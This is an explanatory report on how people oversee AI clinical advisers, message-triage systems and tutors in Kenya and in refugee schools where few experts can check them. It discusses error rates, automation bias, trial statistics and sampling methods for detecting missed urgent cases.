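# Overseeing AI tutors and triage systems where almost no experts can check them

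## Why ordinary oversight fails where experts are scarce

In places with few doctors and trained teachers, AI systems now advise health workers, sort patients' messages by urgency and tutor children. Many of the newer systems run on large language models, which learn to read and write ordinary language from vast amounts of text. A single system can give thousands of answers a day. There may be only a handful of people in the district who can judge those answers, such as physicians or qualified mathematics teachers, or the nearest may work in another city, or there may be none at all.

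Oversight is how people find an AI system's errors, correct them, learn from them and stop the system if needed. Hospitals in rich countries mostly do this by having a clinician check the system's output. This fails where hardly anyone is qualified to check, and somebody has to work out what experts can still achieve in a few hours a week.

### How few experts there are

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) cite both figures in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* to explain why they tested an AI adviser in Kenyan clinics. Because doctors are scarce, much of Kenya's primary care falls to clinical officers, non-physicians with a three-year diploma who diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no senior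 colleague to ask.

The same paper cites an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. So poor care kills people, as lack of care does. This is much of the appeal of a tool that might improve a clinical officer's decisions, and also a reason to worry about one that might make them worse.

Checking also takes up a larger share of experts' time where experts are scarce. If one doctor reviews AI output full time, the district with 30 doctors loses more than 3% of its physicians, while the district with 390 loses about a quarter of 1%. A physician abroad could do the reviewing instead, but may not know which drugs the clinic stocks or what patients mean by a local word for fever.

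Counts for refugee schools are patchier. About 13.1 million refugee children were of school age in 2025, and 5.8 million of them were out of school, according to a report by the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, relayed by allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). Nobody knows exactly how many of those in school have a trained teacher. In *The Unbreakable Promise*, UNHCR's previous annual report on refugee education, Chavez Villegas (2025) calls the data scarce. In the 21 countries that supplied any, an average of 64% of teachers working with refugee pupils had the minimum required qualifications in 2024. The shortage is clearer in the number of refugee pupils per qualified teacher, which in primary schools was 148 in Ethiopia, 157 in Chad, 244 in Kenya and 298 in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

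In the last term of 2025, Uganda's refugee-hosting areas had 93 primary pupils per teacher, against a national standard of 53, and 122 per classroom, according to UNHCR's *Education Dashboard*. Schools there laid off 2,531 trained teachers during the year as humanitarian funding fell. Papadopoulos (2025), an education officer at UNHCR, writes that more than 60% of teachers in Chad's camps are "community teachers" with no clear path to certification.

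So far, these classrooms have used AI mostly in small pilots, many of them meant more to help teachers than to teach children. Brookings' *AI in education emergencies should start with supporting teachers* (2026) describes these pilots and reports that direct evidence on how well such tools work in humanitarian settings is still limited.

### Detecting, correcting, learning, stopping

An example helps distinguish the four tasks that make up oversight. A woman late in pregnancy tells a nurse that she has a bad headache and blurred vision. These can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The nurse types the symptoms into an advice program, which classifies them as routine and suggests a painkiller.

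To *detect* the error, somebody has to notice that the advice is wrong, either from medical knowledge at the time or from what later happens to the woman. To *correct* it, somebody has to act while she can still be reached. To *learn* from it, somebody has to record the error, find others like it and report the pattern to whoever can change the program, quite possibly a company in another country. To *stop* the system, somebody needs both the power and a working method to take it out of use.

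Any of the four can succeed while the rest fail. The nurse may ignore the advice on the screen, take the patient's blood pressure and correct her care within a minute. But if the nurse tells no one, the next clinic gets the same advice tomorrow. An auditor who finds the exchange in the records a month later is too late to help this woman but may still help others.

### Three ways of putting people in charge

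Discussions of human oversight usually distinguish three models, which European guidelines from 2019 called human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command.

Human-in-the-loop oversight requires a person to approve each output before it takes effect. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises an article in which the law professor W. Nicholson Price II argues that current oversight relies too heavily on this model. Where doctors are few, reviewing every output takes too much of their time. Suppose a system gives 5,000 answers a day and a physician needs two minutes to judge each. The reviews would take about 167 hours a day, which is full-time work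 for 21 physicians on eight-hour shifts. A district with 30 doctors would have nine left to see patients.

The usual response to a shortage of experts is to have the frontline worker using the system, whether a nurse, clinical officer or community health worker, approve its outputs. A human still formally checks every output, but that worker needed the advice and may be unable to judge it.

A human on the loop watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong. This takes far fewer hours than checking every output, because the monitor reads only samples, complaints and alerts. It works only if errors show up in that material, and the most dangerous errors often don't appear there.

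A human in command decides whether to use the system, for which patients or pupils, and within what limits. This role usually falls to a body such as a health ministry, a chain of clinics or an aid agency. It requires few expert hours, and many of them can be used before launch. But the body cannot decide sensibly without knowing how often the system errs, and only people who have checked some outputs can tell it. This model of oversight, like the others, therefore requires someone to sample and judge outputs.

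### What a person needs in order to be a safeguard

A person assigned to oversee an AI system may still be unable to protect anyone. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a 2026 commentary in which Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set out four conditions for human judgment to work as a safety mechanism. The person must know the system, have enough time to weigh its output, have the authority to dispute its advice and be able in practice to step in. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a study that uses newborn hospital discharge as its test case, mentions a very similar list from research on healthcare AI. It also shows that some of these conditions can be met without the others, because staff who recognised a problem, or even escalated it, did not necessarily gain any control over the final decision.

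All four conditions seem to assume that the overseer knows the subject. That is reasonable in a hospital, where the overseer is a doctor, though one who may not understand the software. The assumption is often false where experts are scarce, so "knowledge" has to cover both how the system tends to go wrong and what the right answer would have been.

A nurse working alone in a rural clinic has authority, at least over the patient in front of her, because no treatment happens unless she gives it. She can intervene by ignoring the screen, and she knows a fair amount of medicine. She runs short of time first. In the Nairobi-area clinics that Agweyu and colleagues studied, the median visit lasted 11 minutes, and those clinics had clinical officers and electronic records. A nurse alone with a full waiting room has to take the history, examine, treat and write notes in about as long, and every minute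 she spends questioning the program's advice leaves less time for the next patient. She soon runs short of knowledge too. She can easily tell good advice from bad on a common cold, but on a rare and dangerous illness, where the advice could matter most, she may have nothing to compare it with.

*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), a Lancet Viewpoint, gives limits of this kind as one reason why human review of medical AI functions "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". That seems about right for checks that nobody has time to carry out, but it is probably too strong as a general verdict, since a nurse who catches one bad dose has protected somebody.

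In a camp classroom, the first thing oversight lacks is knowledge of the subject. The children may learn from tablets while a facilitator, an adult who need not be a trained teacher, keeps the class going. If the tutoring program accepts 2/5 as the sum of 1/2 and 1/3, a facilitator who never learned fractions well will not notice the mistake. A good teacher would recognize it but would have little time to look for it. Papadopoulos describes one such teacher, James Manirakiza, who teaches mathematics to a Primary Six class of 99 in Uganda's Rwamwanja settlement. In a 40-minute lesson, he could look at each child's screen for about 24 seconds if he did nothing else.

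Classroom teachers also have little authority. Some refugee teachers earn as little as $16 a month, without job security, and much of their training depends on donors. A teacher in this position would presumably find it hard to tell a donor that its tablets teach fractions wrongly. She cannot correct the lesson herself. She can lock the tablets away, but the children may then have no mathematics lessons at all.

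The two settings also differ in how soon an error comes to light. A patient the nurse wrongly sends home may come back sicker within days, or she may die at home without the clinic hearing of it. A child who learns a wrong method can use it for months before an exam reveals it, and by then nobody is likely to trace it to the tablet.

### Counting errors

An example with invented numbers shows why the worst mistakes are hard to see. In one day, 1,000 patients message a clinic, and 20 of them need urgent attention. An AI system triages the messages, sorting them by how urgently they need a response.

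| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags as urgent | 16 | 50 | 66 |
| System treats as routine | 4 | 930 | 934 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity*, also known as recall, is the share of truly urgent cases that the system flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The other four are *missed urgent cases*, or false negatives. *Specificity* is the share of non-urgent cases that the system correctly does not flag, here 930 out of 980, or 95%. The other 50 are false alarms, which take up staff time but do not cause deaths.

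Overall accuracy, the figure most likely to appear in a brochure, is nearly useless here. The system sorts 946 of the 1,000 messages correctly, or 94.6%, but a program that treated every message as routine would score 98% while missing all 20 urgent patients.

Now suppose a nurse monitors this system by reviewing the 66 messages it flagged. She finds 50 false alarms and none of the four missed cases, because those are in the routine pile, which she never reads. She may well conclude that the system is overcautious. To discover that it also misses urgent cases, someone has to read messages from the routine pile, where about one in 230 is urgent. A random sample of 50 would have roughly a one-in-five chance of including even one.

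Having the nurse read everything does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose she would recognise 18 of the 20 urgent cases on her own, and she now reads all 1,000 messages with the system's label beside each. If she read as carefully as before, she would probably catch at least three of the four urgent cases the system missed, bringing the total to 19 or 20. (Perhaps fewer, since messages the software misjudges may also mislead people.) But people tend to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, which is known as *automation bias*. If the label "routine" leads her to skim and she catches only one of the four, she and the system together find 17, one fewer than she would have found alone, even though she has approved every message.

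*Beyond the Algorithm*, an article on AI and clinical decisions in Africa, describes oversight that remains formally in place but weakens in practice because practitioners defer to the machine even when they have reasons to question it. Clinicians who dismiss correct advice also lose patients whom the system could have helped, so a high rate of disagreement with the machine does not prove that oversight is good.

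### How this differs from scalable oversight

AI safety researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for a related but harder problem, which is how to supervise an AI system on tasks too difficult or too long for anyone to judge the output reliably. One proposal is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. The clinic and the camp school don't need such methods, because experts can judge the answers their systems give. Any competent obstetrician knows what to do about headache and blurred vision late in pregnancy, and any trained mathematics teacher can add 1/2 and 1/3. But each check takes minutes of an expert's time, and a programme has enough of that time to check only a few outputs, so it has to choose which ones.

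Experts disagree, so the programme may have to pay two or three physicians to judge a hard case. Other AI models can do some of the grading, but they stretch the budget only to the extent that their grades match the experts'. The facilitator with the tablets can get a reliable reply when she passes on a doubt, because somebody can judge the answers she sees. She cannot judge them herself, though, so the two problems must look much the same to her.

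## AI advice to clinical officers in Nairobi's Penda clinics

Clinical officers are better placed to judge an AI system's answers than the facilitator with the tablets, because they have a diploma in clinical medicine and can examine the patient. Penda Health, a private company whose 16 clinics in and around Nairobi receive about 400,000 visits a year, relies on them to judge the advice of a program called AI Consult. Since February 2024, the program has offered them advice inside the electronic record where they type their notes. Several studies of AI Consult give evidence on how often it errs and how well clinicians catch its errors.

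### From a button to a background check

In the first version, a clinical officer who wanted advice pressed a button and chose one of four kinds: a comprehensive consultation of several paragraphs, a one-paragraph summary, a treatment plan or a critique of the notes. The record system sent the details of the visit, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o and displayed the reply in a text box. The officer could act on the advice or ignore it.

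Clinicians' use of the AI tool rose from 4% of visits to 47% in eight months (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*). Some clinicians told the researchers that they reserved it for complex or unclear cases. This leaves some errors unchecked, because a clinician who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask the tool for advice.

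The second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Whenever the clinician completes an important field, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription, and moves on, the software sends everything typed so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose whether to open. Red means a serious concern and opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her decision unchanged.

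In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, recalls thinking that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The AI program displayed a yellow box advising her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri could check the advice on the spot, so she did not need to know how reliable the program was.

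Penda's staff set the boundaries between the colours by rewording the model's instructions and adding examples. In early testing, red alerts appeared so often for gaps in the patient's history that clinicians would have had to drastically change how they wrote their notes to act on all of them, so Penda made that threshold more lenient. It had little choice, since people who see too many alerts start to ignore them. But a more lenient threshold can move a real mistake from red to yellow, where the clinician may never open it, or to green, where she sees only a tick.

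### What physicians found in the 2024 records

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) is a retrospective review of the button version. Clinicians used that version in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. The researchers drew a random sample of visits in which the clinician had asked for the comprehensive consultation, and a panel of 30 physicians read 1,469 records. Each record contained the clinician's notes from before the advice, the advice and the final notes.

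The physicians found hallucinations, meaning fabricated or clinically inaccurate content, in 50 replies (3.4%). In one, the model took "FGC", the clinic's shorthand for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. A clinical officer would presumably notice that mistake immediately. Harmful advice is harder to spot, and the physicians found it in 115 replies (7.8%). Most often, the model had recommended an unsuitable drug or failed to mention an important alternative diagnosis. The physicians rated 37 of these replies as major safety concerns and the rest as minor.

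The clinicians' own first notes contained far more problems. The physicians had a safety concern about 547 of the notes (37%) and judged the possible harm severe or life-threatening in 137. So there were many errors for the program to correct, and whether patients benefited depended on which advice clinicians took.

| | Fully | Partly | Not at all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful AI advice that reached the final notes | 25 | 42 | 48 | 115 |
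| Risk in the clinician's first notes that AI advice reduced | 67 | 51 | 420 | 538 |

Harmful advice reached the final notes, wholly or partly, in 67 of 115 cases, or 58%. Advice reduced an existing risk, wholly or partly, in 118 of 538 cases, or 22%. (The total of 538 comes from adding up the outcomes that the paper reports. It is slightly below the 547 first notes with a safety concern, but the percentage comes out the same with either.)

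The paper's abstract wrongly gives 118 as the number of encounters in which the risk was "fully mitigated". The results section gives 67 full and 51 partial reductions. By coincidence, 67 is also the number of harmful items that reached the final notes. Agweyu and colleagues also describe the 22% as a share of the cases in which the program gave beneficial advice. It is closer to a share of all the cases with a risk to remove, because the program had given no explicit helpful guidance in 58 of the 420 cases where the clinician carried on regardless. Excluding those 58 raises the share to about 25%. If only full effects count, the contrast shrinks to 22% for harmful advice and 12% for helpful advice.

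Inertia may explain some of the gap between 58% and 22%, though clinicians may also have preferred bad advice to good. A clinician has to change something to remove a risk, and in 62% of the visits clinicians changed nothing in response to the program. Following harmful advice may require no change. When the researchers looked again at the cases rated as major concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who does nothing in such a case ends up with harmful advice in the final notes, and the result for the patient is the same as if the clinician had chosen to follow it.

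Some of the ratings are open to doubt. One physician contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns, and many of the 37 were matters of judgment. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the cases rated harmful and found no patient who had come to harm, although a patient who went elsewhere for care might not appear in either. The review also covered only the comprehensive consultation, which made up 15% of clinicians' requests, according to Obong'o and colleagues. Busy clinicians mostly wanted the summary, and the share of summaries that are harmful could be higher or lower than 7.8%.

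Even so, the physicians noticed problems that the clinicians and Penda's own quality team had missed. Obong'o and colleagues report that clinicians rated 31% of the replies and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs up. Soon after launch, the quality team had audited 100 random cases. One had too few notes to judge, and the team rated none of the other replies unsafe. If 7.8% of replies had been harmful by the team's standard, the chance of finding none in 99 would have been about one in 3,000. The team was presumably using a laxer standard than the physicians or looking at easier cases. An organisation that relied only on the clinicians' ratings and the audit would have thought the advice almost free of danger.

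### Fewer errors, once managers pushed

Penda and OpenAI then studied the background version. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave it to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. These clinicians handled about half of the nearly 40,000 visits in the study. For the other clinicians, the software ran in *shadow mode*, recording alerts without displaying them. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

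In the main study period, from March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). A confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. These are relative reductions. We can calculate from the other figures Korom and colleagues give that raters found diagnostic errors in roughly 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

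That standard was strict, or at least different from the patients'. Penda routinely phones patients eight days after a visit. Only about 39% answered, and of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The raters also agreed with each other only modestly. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of physicians scored 0.23 on whether a diagnosis contained an error and 0.22 on whether a treatment did.

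OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. The raters were not told which clinicians had the tool, which guards against their deliberately favoring that group. But clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which can make the same care look better.

The most useful result for oversight is the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last verdict on some part of the visit was still red. At first the share was between 35% and 40% whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda's managers read the red alerts, found them mostly sound and started a campaign in which respected colleagues coached clinicians every week and each clinician received a personal left-in-red rate and a ranking against peers. The engineers also made the software faster. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among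 the others. Diagnostic and treatment errors had not fallen significantly in the first month, before the campaign.

The alerts alone did not get clinicians to respond well. Managers had to work at it, and it also took clinicians more time, with a median of 16.4 minutes per patient against 13.0 without the tool. Penda's measure, the rate of visits left in red, also treats a clinician who rightly rejects a mistaken red alert the same as one who ignores a correct alert. Pushing the rate down therefore rewards agreement with the model. That helps while the alerts are mostly right, but it would do harm if a new version of the model made them worse, because clinicians would have learned to comply.

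One death from the first month was that of an infant who came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The program generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. At that stage the alerts did not always appear on the screen, and Penda did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them, so nobody can now establish whether the clinician saw the warning.

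### The randomized trial

From April to July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues ran a trial to test whether patients did better when clinical officers used the background version. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with it (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

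Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment, however, the odds ratio was 0.77, which means roughly 23% fewer failures with the tool, since failures were rare. The confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, and the trial did not establish a benefit.

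The two figures can point in opposite directions because the adjustment took account of which clinic and which clinical officer each patient saw, and the groups were spread very unevenly over the clinics. The group with the tool included 1,088 patients from the Zimmerman clinic and 90 from the Pipeline clinic, while the group without it included 401 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there will look worse even if the tool makes no difference. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect.

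| | Failures with tool | Failures without tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The most likely explanation for the reversal at Penda is Simpson's paradox, in which a tool does better within each clinic but worse when the clinics are combined. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, though each was very imprecise. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it depends on a statistical model, and a reader could reasonably distrust a result that changes direction under adjustment.

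The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Few interventions halve anything in primary care, where most patients get better anyway. A standard approximation shows how quickly the required size grows when the effect is smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂, each group needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

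patients. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients.

Deaths and hospital admissions affected 17 patients without the tool (0.37%) and 14 with it (0.30%). A trial would need about 81,000 patients in all to detect a 30% fall, from 0.37% to 0.26%. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, and adding the 50% that Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this raises the total to over 120,000. Simulations for the trial also gave more than 100,000, and Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that the number was about 139,000. The team decided that it could not justify extending the trial that far.

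The same arithmetic limits what the trial can show about harm. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious events, including six deaths, to the tool, which is reassuring about common dangers but not rare ones. If the tool killed one patient in 10,000, there would be a 63% chance of no such death among 4,693 patients, but about 40 such deaths a year across Penda's 400,000 visits. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract, but warn in the discussion that the trial could not detect rare severe harms.

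Physicians who read 2,000 of the trial's notes did find that clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans, much as Korom's raters had. This time the median visit was the same length in both groups. The trial's funding was also more independent, as the Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. However, Agweyu and colleagues disclose that two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

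### What red alerts reveal about clinicians, and what they hide

The trial's physicians also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with a red alert. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases.

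The clinicians' usual mistake was to reject a good correction or accept only part of it, rather than to follow bad advice. The physicians placed only 82 of the 1,000 pieces of advice outside the two safe categories, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to advice they considered sound.

The 71.6% probably overstates how badly clinicians behaved, because a physician reading the notes afterwards cannot see whether the patient could afford the test or the pharmacy had the drug in stock. One clinician complained to Korom and colleagues of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Still, such cases would have to be very common for 71.6% to be a good result. Because most of the advice clinicians refuse is fine, a programme also cannot use their refusals as a guide to where the AI is wrong.

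The program had raised a red alert in all 1,000 cases, so the 4.2% measures only how often its objections were unsafe. It does not cover visits in which the clinician made a dangerous mistake and the program displayed a green tick.

Korom's raters read visits of every colour, and their results suggest that the program misses many errors. They found errors in 20.5% of the diagnoses and 33.6% of the treatments that the program had left green. The rates for red were higher, at 46.2% and 68.1%, so the colours do help identify errors in diagnosis and treatment. They did not help with the choice of diagnostic tests, where the raters found errors in 29.4% of red cases and 30.7% of green ones. Given how much the raters disagreed, many of these errors must be debatable and many of the rest minor, but by this measure a clinician who takes green to mean that her treatment plan is right will be wrong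 about a third of the time.

Penda also learned of a few misses from patient safety reports, which any staff member can file. Korom and colleagues describe three cases in which the program failed to suggest a safer course. One clinician had misdiagnosed a child with a peptic ulcer, another had prescribed a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, and a third had overlooked a positive test for a stomach infection. Staff filed only 12 reports across both groups in ten weeks, and a report depends on somebody noticing that the patient was harmed or nearly harmed.

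### Doctors and wrong advice

At Penda, the more common failing was to ignore good advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment in Pakistan on the opposite danger, automation bias, in which people follow a machine's bad advice. The 44 doctors who took part had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

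Doctors given sound AI suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given suggestions with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The score appears to average all six cases. If so, and if the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. Looking at the suggestions was optional, but about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

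The experiment was small, and half of the suggestions in the spoiled set were wrong, far more than at Penda. Every doctor also had access to AI advice, so the results cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. The results are still worrying for Penda because the participants had full medical degrees and training in this problem, and they knew that the cases were a test. A clinical officer has less medical training and, with patients waiting, less time to judge the advice.

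More experience helps people resist wrong AI advice, but not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

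These results are compatible with what happened at Penda. People who ignore most alerts when busy may still follow a wrong one when it is plausible and they are unsure. Coaching clinicians to heed alerts, as Penda did, can lead them to ignore fewer alerts but follow more wrong ones, because it doesn't help them recognise the 4% that are unsafe.

### A stricter check in newborn units

Public hospitals in Bungoma County, in rural western Kenya, have tried AIFYA, a tablet program based on a version of GPT-4 that advises nurses, clinical officers and doctors on newborn care. Users must acknowledge, modify or reject each recommendation before continuing, whereas a clinician at Penda can skip a yellow alert without opening it. AIFYA logs each choice and links each recommendation to the page of the national protocol it is based on.

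In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026), two newborn specialists judged the program's recommendations in 118 scenarios, and a third settled disagreements. They rated 88 as correct (75%), 18 as partly correct (15%) and 12 as incorrect, meaning potentially unsafe or contrary to the guidelines (10%). Many of the disagreements over doses concerned extremely premature babies, for whom a small mistake in adjusting for weight matters a great deal. The researchers picked the scenarios to cover common conditions and difficult doses, so 10% is not an estimate of how often the program errs on the ward.

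The links to the protocol were correct in 113 of the 118 scenarios, and the researchers present this as an aid to checking. The links help only up to a point, because just five were wrong, which means at least seven of the 12 incorrect recommendations came with a correct link. A nurse who follows such a link finds a real page on the right subject, but she still has to notice that the advice misapplies it to the baby in front of her. That takes much the same knowledge as working out the dose herself.

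The log of acceptances, changes and rejections could have shown how well the staff did this, but Kuria and colleagues do not report it. Their specialists assessed the program's advice without looking at what the staff did with it. Requiring a response guarantees that staff click on every recommendation, but it is still unknown whether it makes them think about the advice, although the hospitals presumably have the data to find out. The staff seem to see the risk, since about half of the 33 who answered a survey named over-dependence on the technology as their main concern. The paper is also inconsistent about its basic numbers, giving two, three or four hospitals and 532 or 550 babies.

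### What could continue after a trial

During the Penda trial, three groups besides the clinical officers checked for harm to patients. Research assistants, who did not know which patients had seen a clinician with the tool, telephoned every patient on days 3 and 14. If nobody answered, they tried again daily. Six Kenyan family physicians, each with at least ten years' experience, judged the results. Two of them independently reviewed each reported event, and a third decided if they disagreed. An independent safety board received every report of a death or hospital admission within 48 hours, reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients, and could recommend that the researchers change, suspend or end the trial.

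The researchers' follow-up calls lost touch with about 1% of patients, whereas Penda's routine calls on day 8 miss about 61%. They lost 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the group without the tool, an imbalance that could hide a few extra failures in the AI group. The researchers had excluded people who could not or would not take calls, so a rural clinic whose patients share telephones would probably reach a smaller share of them.

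Penda has about 1,100 visits a day. Calling every patient twice, at an assumed five minutes a call, would take about 183 hours a day, or 23 people working full time. Calling a random 5% would take one person and a little help. This suits a place with few experts, because the callers need no medical degree and the physicians would have few cases to read. If treatment fails for 2% of patients, the 55 patients called each day would include about one failure. The calls also include patients whose visits the program marked green, so they can reveal dangers it missed.

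A clinic using this method after the trial should show the reviewing physicians the AI's advice. The trial's physicians judged treatment failures without seeing it, which kept the comparison fair, but a clinic needs to find out whether the program contributed to a failure and whether the clinician could have caught it. Once every clinician has the tool, the clinic would also lose its comparison group. A rise in failures might then come from a new version of the model or from a bad malaria season, and the clinic could not tell which from the calls alone.

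The safety board would cost the least to keep, since its members meet only occasionally. It would rely on the calls and the physicians for information. It would last only as long as Penda chose to keep it, because the Kenyan regulator had decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

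## Sorting mothers' text messages in Kenya and India

At Penda, a clinical officer sees the program's advice before acting on it, and the patient is in the room. But when a pregnant woman texts a health service from home, software determines whether a nurse reads her message at all. If the software makes a mistake, she may be the only person who can notice.

The Kenyan nonprofit Jacaranda Health runs one such service, PROMPTS, for women who attend public clinics. It is free and works on any basic phone. The service grew out of automated appointment reminders, which women unexpectedly answered. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that women sent fewer than 100 questions a day when Jay Patel, the director of technology, joined Jacaranda, and that they now send about 15,000.

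### One message through PROMPTS

Edna Chizi, who lives in a small town north of Mombasa, was nine months pregnant when her baby stopped moving. She wondered if this was another false alarm, so she texted PROMPTS. Hamilton tells her story in *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*, written for the Rockefeller Foundation, which funds some of Jacaranda's work.

The software first assigns each message a topic and a priority. It must handle English, Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi mixture of the two. If the question is routine, such as whether avocados are safe to eat, the software sends an automatic reply. If it looks urgent, the message goes instead to a special queue, where a nurse can read the woman's earlier questions and phone her. Nurses staff the helpdesk day and night and respond to high-priority messages within a minute, according to Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025),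 in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*.

PROMPTS advised Chizi to go to hospital, and a nurse phoned later to check that she had received care. She had a healthy baby. The phone call is a good safeguard, but presumably only women whose messages reach a nurse get one. If the software had mistaken Chizi's text for a general question about how babies move, she might have received general advice and no call.

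Published figures for how much the software handles alone differ a good deal.

| Period | Questions a day | Automatic replies | Passed to nurses | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 trial (Vatsa and colleagues) | not stated | about 86% | about 14% | not stated |
| Around 2025 (Hamilton) | 10,000–12,000 | about 70% | about 30%, urgent or complex | about 12 |
| September 2026 (NPR) | 15,000 | not stated | about 7% flagged as possibly urgent | 18 |

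The 7% is not directly comparable with the 14% and the 30%, because it leaves out the non-urgent questions that nurses receive when an automatic reply won't do. So the table does not show that urgent messages have become rarer, or that the software now answers 93% of questions on its own. The fall from 86% to 70% may reflect a more cautious program, harder questions or a different way of counting.

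The nurses are busy by any of these figures. If each of the 18 works five eight-hour shifts a week, about 13 would work on any given day. Each would get about 80 of the day's 1,050 urgent messages, or one every six minutes. If 30% of all messages still went to nurses, each would get one about every 80 seconds. They also have to audit the automatic replies.

### The messages nobody flags

Javaid Iqbal Sofi, who studies AI policy at Virginia Tech, asked NPR what happens when a woman describes something urgent and the system treats it as routine: "Would someone catch that? How quickly?"

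Of 15,000 messages a day, PROMPTS flags about 1,050 and leaves 13,950 unflagged. If 0.5% of the unflagged messages were urgent, which is an assumption and not a measurement, the system would miss about 70 urgent messages a day, or more than 25,000 a year.

A system with that many misses could still look excellent. If half of the flagged messages were truly urgent, it would have caught 525 of 595 urgent cases, a sensitivity of 88%, and sorted 96% of all messages correctly. Patel told Hamilton that the model classifies questions by type and urgency with 90–93% accuracy, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of missed emergencies.

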